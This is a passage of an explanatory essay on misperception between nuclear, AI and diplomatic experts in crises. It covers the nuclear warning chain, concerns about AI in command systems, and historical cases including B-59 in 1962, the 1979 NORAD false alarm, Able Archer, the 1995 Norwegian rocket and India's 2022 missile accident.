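# Reducing crisis misperception between nuclear, AI and diplomatic experts

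## The three communities and how a misreading becomes dangerous

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between governments in which the use of nuclear weapons becomes a real possibility. Leaders in a crisis depend on experts to tell them whether a mark on a radar screen is a missile, how far to trust the software that flagged it, and what a foreign minister meant by a particular phrase. Most of this knowledge comes from three professional communities. The nuclear community consists of strategists, war planners and the staff of warning centers and command posts. The AI community consists of researchers and engineers who build artificial intelligence, many at private companies. The diplomatic community consists of foreign ministries, negotiators and arms control officials. The three communities train separately, keep different secrets and seldom work together, so each has to guess at much of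 what the others know and mean, and in a crisis a wrong guess can reach a president within ten minutes.

### Who belongs to each community and what it knows

The guest list of one workshop gives a fair idea of who belongs to the three communities. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), gathered sixty of their members in Washington in April 2025. They included Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces; the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio; staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir; and Rose Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control.

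The workshop was about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. NC3 includes satellites that detect the hot exhaust of missiles and the line over which a president would order a launch. The American version has about 204 systems, according to Sylvia Mishra in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025). Nuclear staff know what those systems can and cannot detect and what each level of warning obliges other people to do, but little of this is common knowledge outside their field. Participants had to agree on what NC3 is before they could discuss AI in it, and Mishra and two colleagues wrote a primer to help them.

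AI researchers know how AI models fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists some of these failures, such as making things up and doing worse on data unlike their training data. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, compare this with a success of nuclear arms control. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI models, with readings that all the experts would accept.

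Diplomats know what other governments have promised, how they worded it, and what they refused to promise. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had worked on that statement for a couple of years, yet one of them declined to call it an agreement, describing it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of the meeting. Talks between officials, like that one, are called Track 1. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts, such as the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear arms since the Cold War.

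Diplomats also use confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival before a missile test. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these differ from arms control because they lower risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons. Mallory Stewart, who ran arms control at the State Department under Biden, thinks AI is a poor fit for these tools. She told Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that nuclear risk is easier to grasp because the weapon's underlying capacity does not keep changing, while AI's does.

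### What keeps them apart

Part of the distance comes from a lack of interest. Pranay Vaddi, formerly senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, described this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast conversation. Nuclear officials were dealing with late, over-budget weapons programs and pressure from Russia and China, and they responded to the new subject with "Why do we need to talk about artificial intelligence". Chris McGuire, a State Department nuclear specialist who moved into technology policy, met the same reaction. In mid-2021, while at the White House, he suggested that the United States declare it would not use AI to decide on nuclear use, and Defense Department staff found the idea weird. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, did include a sentence about keeping a human "in the loop". McGuire thinks it got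 in almost because the Pentagon had more pressing concerns.

These are two Americans speaking from memory, and McGuire adds that everyone now thinks about the subject daily. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

The communities also know too little about each other's fields. Vaddi says he "can't hang" with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can do for his own area of work, and that many people in nuclear policy are in the same position. Fujimoto and Benz, in turn, urge AI researchers to learn what arms control experts mean by stability, verification and deterrence, and they expect some newcomers to balk at the claim that deterrence requires the ability to retaliate catastrophically.

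Secrecy makes the gap hard to close through study. Much of what nuclear staff know is classified, and an AI engineer without a security clearance (a government's permission to see secret material) cannot lawfully read it. The organizers of the 2025 workshop got around this by setting the discussion in four imaginary future worlds. This let people talk, but the engineers who attended learned about a fictional command system.

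Companies also keep secrets. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that governments drove the development of nuclear weapons, while private firms drive the development of AI. To judge a military AI system, an outsider might need its code, training data, logs and weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does). Fujimoto and Benz can only propose that the parties negotiate which of these to disclose. A nuclear officer with every government clearance may therefore have no right to inspect the AI software they use.

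Separate careers also matter because training changes what people notice. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), cites an experiment in which executives from sales, accounting and production all received the same data about a company. When asked what would be best for the whole company, they gave answers that reflected their own departments' concerns. The three communities also publish in different places. Fujimoto and Benz made their appeal at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which a nuclear planner has little reason to attend. Strategists published their concerns about AI in the Texas National Security Review.

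The division into three communities is a simplification, since people within one government, and within one community, also disagree. Hersman, Younis and colleagues report in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that technical, operational and policy staff in the United States lack common views about how useful surveillance technology is, how provocative its use would look, and how easily an enemy could tamper with it. Conventional and nuclear war planners also start from different assumptions, although they would rely on many of the same sensors in a crisis. Some people do move between communities. McGuire did, which is partly why his account is useful.

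### What a misperception is

A misperception is a false belief about what another party intends, can do, knows or means by its words. Jervis established the idea in the study of international politics. His 1968 article starts from the observation that a government has to form an image of others to predict them, and that the image may be wrong. He developed this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976; new edition 2017), where he argued that leaders' beliefs depart from reality in patterns that an observer can detect and explain.

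Being wrong about a fact is a different error from being wrong about what the other side believes. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis notes that people's perceptions differ both from reality and from the perceptions of others. An officer who mistakes a piece of an old rocket for an incoming missile is wrong about a fact. President Theodore Roosevelt was wrong about a belief in 1907 and 1908, when he played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain Japan. The British thought Washington was the one that needed a warning, and they became less willing to help him. A better sensor would correct the officer's error, but Roosevelt needed someone who knew how London saw him.

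*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) separates misperceptions of what a state can do from misperceptions of what it intends. AI makes what a state can do harder to judge. Planners can count ships and warheads, and their physics is well understood. The AI Frontiers guest essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that nobody can count AI capability that way, and that even a good benchmark score would not reveal how a system performs in battle. So a state may misjudge its own AI as badly as its rival's.

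Several of Jervis's hypotheses describe the three communities rather well. People fit new information into what they already believe. A message is easily misunderstood when the sender and receiver have different concerns in mind, especially if each assumes the other shares theirs. People who have spent months on a plan think its meaning is obvious to those who missed the meetings. Governments also tend to take a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole state, since most of their information comes from there. In 1918 the Allies misjudged what Japan would do in Siberia partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, who was in a minority. A diplomat who hears today that a rival keeps AI out of launch decisions has learned what the rival's foreign ministry thinks, but the ministry may not know what the missile forces are installing.

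Secrecy adds to the same problem inside a single government. Jervis quotes the official Roger Hilsman as saying that people who knew of the American spy flights over the Soviet Union in the 1950s could make better sense of some Soviet statements than people who did not. Jervis adds that those who knew could also go wrong, by assuming that the Soviet speaker knew of the flights too.

Jervis called his article a research note. He supports it with historical examples and laboratory studies of individuals, and he warns that the laboratory findings should be applied to organizations only with great care. He also does not treat error as proof of a closed mind. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his existing theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's theory happened to be right. Jervis therefore proposes modest safeguards. He advises decision-makers to write down in advance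 what evidence would count against their view, and to have people around them who believe in the unpopular reading and have a stake in it. He concedes that this takes resources and causes internal quarrels.

### How a false belief widens a crisis

Nuclear strategists judge a crisis largely by its effect on strategic stability, which in its narrower sense means that no side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The usual example is two rivals whose missile submarines cannot be found. Neither could escape retaliation, so neither gains from a surprise attack. Stability also depends on whether each side believes its submarines can stay hidden, and on the same podcast two friendly former colleagues disagreed about that. Vaddi said he does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, while McGuire called himself "profoundly worried" and would not bet on hiding submarines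 over the next five to ten years. A planner in Moscow or Beijing, who has to guess what American technology can do, could settle on either view, and the more pessimistic one is a reason to keep weapons ready to launch more quickly.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side crossed a line it did not know the other had drawn. The *Introduction* to the Texas National Security Review's roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability gives the standard case. Some satellites and communications networks serve conventional and nuclear forces at once. An attacker who disables one to win a conventional battle may appear to be blinding the other side before a nuclear strike.

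A false warning is a report of an attack that is not taking place. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and the alarm led to an emergency conference call. This account comes from *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group.

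### From a sensor to a president

The American procedure has a fuller public record than any other. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, described it minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. The procedure begins when an infrared satellite detects a missile's plume during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. The data go at once to several warning centers, including Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

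An expert then labels the event. About four minutes after launch, the warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), written after a run of false alarms, explains that detecting a launch and judging whether it threatens anyone are separate steps. An older account of the routine, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, shows how much that judgment depends on one person, NORAD's command director, who checks with the sensor sites and then tells everyone on the conference line whether the launch is a threat.

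Other people act on the label, and it can reach them without the evidence behind it. In the Cold War system, calls escalated from routine conferences to a Threat Assessment Conference and then a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the national leadership. The Harvard Crimson reported 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, another 148 held because displays seemed to show a possible attack, and five Threat Assessment Conferences. There had never been a Missile Attack Conference. During one false alarm of the period, according to a document at the National Security Archive, the US Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because someone had convened a Threat Assessment Conference. When asked for its judgment, NORAD reported no attack because the warning sensors were showing nothing.

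Labels also reflect policies that an outsider would not recognize. A 2026 Nautilus Institute summary of a Strategic Command instruction, released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes a doctrine of "assured" warning for regional conflicts, which accepts possible false warnings to gain more time to alert people. A diplomat or an engineer could easily take "assured" to mean certain.

If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president between the fourth and the ninth minute. Then the head of Strategic Command presents the threat, the options for response and their consequences. Global Zero allots about a minute to this briefing. The satellite readings and the crew's doubts reach the president only as a confidence level and a list of options.

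Leaders then have to decide within minutes. The AI Frontiers essay puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which defenders detect later, cut it to under ten. Leaders short of time tend to lock in on the first idea raised. Jervis reports a similar pattern in laboratory experiments, where people were very reluctant to give up a first guess once they had found partial support for it. Congress was worried enough about the time pressure to order a study of ways to lengthen the decision time. That study, Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, opens with the fear that the United States might launch on a false warning.

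National Security Archive records also describe two reassuring cases. In one false alarm, officers at two headquarters noticed oddities in the warning data in under a minute, and the threat assessment dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. In March 1980, the projected track of a missile from a Soviet test included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The resulting conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

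These recoveries depended on people who could compare a display with the sensors behind it, and AI could weaken that check. The roundtable's *Introduction* raises the worry that software that merges many sensors into one judgment may be unable to show how it reached that judgment. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, would add to that false confidence. By contrast, Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, encountered NC3 operators who distrust the new tools and the data fed into them. Both trust and distrust cause problems if operators cannot tell when a tool is reliable.

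### A fact that never arrives and a fact that someone misreads

Suppose that in a tense week such software rates the movements of a rival's missile brigade as launch preparation, with high confidence. The engineer who built it knows that a high score means little when the training data contained nothing like the pattern. The rival's foreign ministry has told an embassy that the brigade is on exercise, but the embassy's cable is still unread at its own foreign ministry. The watch officer, who knows neither of these things, passes the rating on because "high confidence" on a warning line is grounds for waking the president.

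News of the exercise never reached that room, and the officer misread the score.

Jervis's account of Pearl Harbor, which draws on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, describes both failures. On November 27, 1941, Washington told General Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, whose command worried most about sabotage, took the phrase to mean sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had received the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages that pointed to a possible surprise attack. Had he read them, he would have had reason to interpret the warning differently.

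Missing facts and misread facts need different remedies. A new channel, a wider clearance or a duty to notify can deliver a missing fact, but a faster line to Hawaii would only have brought General Short the words "hostile action" sooner. Agreed definitions and people trained in both fields can prevent a misreading, but they cannot speed up a delayed cable. To find out which failure has occurred, one can ask the receiver to state the fact and then say what they would do about it. Someone the fact never reached will fail the first question, whereas General Short could have repeated his warning word for word but would have failed the second.

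## Past crises in which one group held a fact that another needed

General Short received his warning and misread it. In the five later crises below, the person who had to act usually lacked a fact that someone else had, sometimes someone in the same government.

| Crisis | The fact | Who held it | Who needed it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Small explosive charges were a signal to surface | US Navy, State Department, Soviet Foreign Ministry | Soviet submarine captains | Somewhere between the ministry and the boats |
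| US false alarm, November 1979 | Officers had checked the alarm and dismissed it within minutes | Pentagon and warning staff | Soviet leaders | In Washington, during a quarrel over a letter |
| Able Archer, 1983 | NATO was only exercising, and KGB officers abroad doubted the threat | NATO staffs, KGB officers in London | KGB headquarters and Soviet leaders | In the reports the officers sent home, though historians dispute the whole episode |
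| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | The rocket carried scientific instruments | Norwegian scientists and diplomats | Russian radar crews | Inside the Russian government |
| Indian missile, March 2022 | The launch was an accident | Indian Air Force | Pakistani air defense | In India, for two days |

No AI laboratories were involved in these cases. Their nearest counterparts are the computer staff at the American warning center in 1979 and the people who built a computer model for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in the 1970s.

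### October 1962: the signal to surface

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put a naval quarantine around Cuba, and its Navy needed a way to signal submerged Soviet submarines to surface. On October 24 the Navy settled on "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", after which the submarine should surface on an easterly course. The State Department passed this procedure to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry. But the captains of the Soviet submarines near Cuba told interviewers decades later that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

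Each of these four boats carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and the captains had spoken instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes, and the captains did not know that the small charges American destroyers dropped were a signal to surface. John Peterson, a retired American officer whose ship had dropped such charges, conceded in 2002 that they might have sounded very different to the men underneath.

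The documents trace the notice only as far as the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The ministry may never have given it to the navy, or the navy may have had no way to reach submarines that stayed deep to avoid detection. Either way, the State Department had done what diplomats normally do and had no obvious reason to check further.

Of the boats, B-59 came closest to using its torpedo, on October 27. Its radio intercept officer, Vadim Orlov, gave the best-known account to the Russian journalist Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, Captain Valentin Savitsky shouted "We're going to blast them now!" He then controlled his temper, consulted brigade chief of staff Vasily Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface.

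Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, gave a different account in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, met searchlights and gunfire, concluded that war had begun, and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

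In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived on instinct and then treated the situation as war. He did not describe his own part, and he mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when referring to a newspaper headline he resented. He was the only eyewitness on the tower to leave an account, but he also wanted to protect the navy's name. Two other crew members later supported the story of a nuclear order, but neither had been on the tower, and the report the captains drafted in December 1962 omits the incident. Savitsky probably gave some such order, but nobody knows how close the crew came to a launch.

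The lesson depends on which version is true. If Savitsky lost his temper underwater, with charges going off around the hull, the missing notice was close to the cause, and a crew that knew the signal would have had much less reason to think it was under attack. If he lost it on the surface, the notice would have helped little, because it covered neither searchlights nor cannon fire. The outcome would then have depended on Arkhipov's ability to recognize a signal.

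Nobody learned from the incident for a generation, because the captains hid it and the Americans did not know it had happened. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on signals between their navies in 1972 without knowing about Savitsky's order.

### November 1979: a false alarm and a quarrel over a letter

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him aboard. Officers dismissed the alarm in under six minutes because satellites and radars were detecting no missiles.

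Software that simulated an attack, which was being tested on one of NORAD's computers, somehow moved onto the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. His staff had foreseen the hazard. They told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for tests, but that the request had failed for lack of funds.

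Soviet leaders certainly read about the alarm in the American press, where the New York Times's sources wrongly claimed that the warning had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. On November 13 Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to President Carter. In the text at the National Security Archive, Brezhnev was willing to accept that the alarm was a mistake ("Let it be so"). He thought it was worse that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice without the knowledge of the President".

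The Pentagon's answer was that officers had compared the display with the sensors, found nothing to support it and stopped before the point where they would have brought in the president. The White House may also have known more than the newspapers did. Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. The Archive places those calls on November 9, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places them in another false alarm the following June. If the Archive is right, the press report that most upset Brezhnev was false.

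Three weeks later, Moscow received a rebuke. The Pentagon's draft reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, also wanted a sharp answer. NATO was due to decide on December 12 whether to put new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS was already repeating the letter's argument. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom therefore called the letter "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". He reported that the Pentagon thought even a milder draft by Gates was much too soft. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, had told Odom that no reply was needed, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside this.

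Shulman gave his view in a memo of November 16, which the National Security Archive has published. He thought it was not very sensible to look for hidden motives in Brezhnev's letter, since Washington would also worry if it heard of a similar alarm on the Soviet side. He added that false alerts were "not a rare" event and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He called the proposed reply kindergarten stuff and asked why it had to be "so gratuitously snotty". He suggested instead telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable, that the press accounts were incomplete and therefore misleading, that several safeguards had worked, and that Washington agreed there should be no errors in such matters. Shulman also noticed that the procedure for an all-out attack made no provision for telling the secretary of state.

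Vance approved the harsher reply by accident. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the matter. On December 4 a State Department official below the rank of assistant secretary handed it to the Soviet embassy. The reply insisted that American forces were under "reliable control" and did not address Brezhnev's point about errors. The Soviets answered that they had written out of a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

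The United States gave its allies the explanation that Brezhnev had needed. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable of November 28, instructed the American mission to NATO to tell allied governments that part of a test scenario had gone out by mistake, that all commands had quickly identified it as false, and that no strategic nuclear units had moved toward a higher alert. The account wrongly blamed the fighters' takeoff on an earlier alert, which the political scientist Scott Sagan later found had never happened. The State Department sent the explanation because it feared that Soviet propaganda would frighten the allies before the December vote.

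Odom may have been right about the Soviets. A letter can express real fear and also be useful as propaganda, and TASS's timing suggests that someone in Moscow saw its propaganda value. But Shulman's draft would have carried little risk under either reading, because it revealed no secrets and gave propagandists no dispute to exploit.

The technical side did change. Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised Carter that nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. His report reached the president with a covering note by Odom, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). More repairs followed in June 1980, after a failing computer chip filled the screens at Strategic Air Command with false missile warnings. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to other command posts until it added a display for that purpose after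 the incident.

The two governments were slower to learn. When Dobrynin asked about the new alarms that June, Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, told him that human judgment removed any danger of war. When reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defense official could only hope that the Soviets had the same safeguards.

### 1981–83: Operation RYaN and Able Archer

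From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, in a program called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the agency that its main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published.

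A computer model had almost the same name, VRYAN. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015, contains the main description of it. The KGB had told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could no longer judge the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The resulting database held tens of thousands of weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

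The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70. Business Insider, quoting the review, gives 40 as the "critical threshold", below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior. The Journal reports that the score fell to 45 at points before Able Archer, and that Soviet leaders would have considered striking first if it reached 40. The Politburo received the results every month.

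These numbers measured relative strength. The KGB's analysts had assumed beforehand that an America with decisive superiority might attack, and entering more data could not test that assumption. A bad year for Soviet currency reserves would presumably have lowered the score and moved the country closer to the danger line, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

The KGB's officers in the West were well placed to question the assumption. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said he never believed in the threat. He said the London office ignored Moscow's demands until it became clear that headquarters was serious. In the summer of 1983 the office sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. Headquarters received the indicators it had asked for but not the doubts of the people collecting them. An *Editorial Note* in the State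 Department's documentary history of the Reagan years includes his account.

In NATO's yearly Able Archer exercise, commanders practiced the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet military reacted to the November 1983 exercise as it never had before. On the evening of November 2, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at thirty minutes' readiness. If all the regiments obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were armed. A second American intelligence report described Soviet aircraft preparing for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons".

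Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the first report on November 5. He told his commander that there was too little evidence to justify raising the American alert level. The second report did not come out until December. Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known earlier what he learned later. His lack of this information may therefore have kept the peace. American intelligence staff who reviewed his memorandum concluded that an officer in the field needs both news of a rival's alert and a timely judgment from the capital about what it means. Without that judgment, they noted, the next officer might recommend a precautionary alert with serious consequences.

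Washington had also unknowingly been sending Moscow confusing evidence. The Advisory Board quotes an FBI finding that some American double agents had passed the Soviets material that could imply plans for a preemptive attack. The Board also found that many American officials could not match secret US military activity with the Soviet moves that might have been a response to it.

The Board concluded that the fear was real among at least some Soviet leaders. It criticized two American intelligence estimates from 1984 for stating flatly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. It proposed that analysts weigh both how likely each serious explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst who thought propaganda was the most likely explanation would then still have had to tell the president how much was at stake if that was wrong.

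The historian Simon Miles disputes the story. In "The War Scare That Wasn't" (Journal of Cold War Studies, 2020), he uses archives from the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly. He argues that the alarming story depends too much on defectors and Western guesses about Moscow, and that the observers' own files from the time do not support it.

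The Perroots memorandum, which became public in 2021 after Miles's article, strengthens the case that something unusual happened on the airfields. It is much weaker evidence that the Politburo expected an attack. Reviewers of the memorandum noted that no other Soviet strategic forces went to such a high state of alert. Gordievsky knew nothing of the air force alert, so his evidence about KGB fears and the evidence from the airfields do not confirm each other, although most retellings join them into one story. The State Department's historians concluded that it "remains unclear" what lay behind the Soviet reaction. It is fairly safe to say that the KGB's system was bad at passing on doubt. The claim that this brought anyone close to war has weaker support.

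Afterwards Perroots arranged for the more highly classified intercepts to reach the intelligence center that served his command. He also suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday of November 7, when it is easy to assume that aircraft are grounded for the holiday. Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, later said that Reagan had long planned to turn toward diplomacy in his second term, and that neither Gordievsky's reporting nor the war scare in general had caused the change.

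### January 1995: a research rocket and a letter about it

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway's Foreign Ministry had notified about thirty countries weeks earlier, including Russia, but nobody told the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The rocket was a large four-stage model that climbed to about 1,450 kilometers, and on the crews' screens it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single such missile might be the first move in an attack, meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars.

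The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, as planned.

Norwegian diplomats had sent notice, as the State Department had in 1962. In both cases the notice went to a foreign ministry, but only military staff could recognize its importance. A clerk who reads that a neighbor will launch a rocket to study the northern lights has no reason to rush the letter to a radar station unless someone has told him what the rocket will look like on radar.

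There are good reasons to doubt the many accounts that treat the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch as the closest the world has come to nuclear war since the Cold War. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is among those who think the story has been exaggerated. Russia's warning system detected the rocket, tracked it and correctly identified it as harmless in time. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and a Russian president seems unlikely to have answered one unexplained rocket with a nuclear strike. The claim about the nuclear briefcase comes mainly from Yeltsin, who was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command. Even so, Norway's advance notice did not reach those who needed it, and the two countries reviewed their notification procedures afterwards.

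### March 2022: a missile and an unused hotline

On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it for the few minutes it was in the air, and the Pakistani military described the intrusion at a press conference the next day. India said nothing publicly until March 11, when its Defence Ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

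The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. It was working, and the two offices had used it a year earlier to renew a ceasefire. Bloomberg reported that India did not use it on the night of the launch, and that air force staff instead rushed to shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches. Bloomberg also reported that Pakistan prepared to strike back but held off because its initial assessment suggested that something was amiss.

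In the earlier cases a message was lost or badly worded, but here nobody sent one. India has not explained why, though some reasons are plausible. The first people to know were also the people who would be blamed, they may not have known for some minutes where the missile had gone, and they probably lacked the authority to call an adversary and admit a launch. At a workshop in Geneva in February 2026, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, said that hotlines in general depend on authority delegated in advance. Even the sturdiest line between two militaries will fail if one party hesitates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026).

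India's inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them in August 2022. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation but did not get one. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles or accidents. The dismissals may make future launch crews more careful, but they could also make them slower to report mistakes.

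### How far five cases can be trusted

A list of crises chosen to illustrate missing facts cannot show how often a notice goes astray without consequence, or how often a crisis grows even though everyone is well informed.

American warning records for 1979 and early 1980 offer a rough check because they cover every alarm, not just the famous ones. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers conferred nearly 150 times about a possible threat to North America, and Hart and Goldwater list only four alarms that went up to the next level. The causes were a piece of falling rocket, the test software, a Soviet training launch with an unusual predicted path, and the bad chip. Better contact between governments might have prevented one of the four, if Moscow had announced its launch, but preventing the other three required better engineering.

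The published record is also incomplete and could be biased in either direction. Submarine captains kept the B-59 story quiet for more than thirty years. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of when its computers or communications gear sent false data, and its spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. Very little is public about alarms in China or Pakistan, or about most of those in the Soviet Union. The worst cases may therefore still be secret. But the stories that do come out are told through memoirs, anniversaries and campaigns, which tend to make them more dramatic.

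All the known cases also ended without nuclear war. Brown took this as proof that human safeguards work. Sagan thinks officials learned too little, since a false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have led more nervous officers to launch bombers, or do something worse. The known cases cannot settle this disagreement, because there is no case that ended in nuclear war to compare them with.

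Writers on nuclear risk often skip these difficulties. For example, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) cites both the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer as crises that show how close states have come to catastrophe through misperception. The Cuban example is reasonable, with the caveats about B-59. Historians still disagree about Able Archer, and a workshop that presents it as settled teaches participants something that may be untrue.

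The five cases are better evidence of how information fails to reach the people who need it than of how often this happens. They show that a notice can reach a foreign ministry and go no further, which is enough to justify checking whether today's notices get through. They can't be used to estimate how much a fix would reduce the risk of war. Records of routine notices would be more informative. Norway had launched hundreds of research rockets from Andøya before 1995, most of them smaller than that year's rocket. A count of how many of those notices reached the radar crews would be more useful than another account of the one that did not, but only Russia could make it.

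### When a government wants to be misread

"Rationalist Explanations for War", a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, begins with the puzzle that wars happen even though they are costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and its rival *a* and *b* respectively. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to its rival. Both do better with any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, and because war has costs, that range always exists. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, A should accept anything above 0.4, and its rival should be willing to concede anything up to 0.6.

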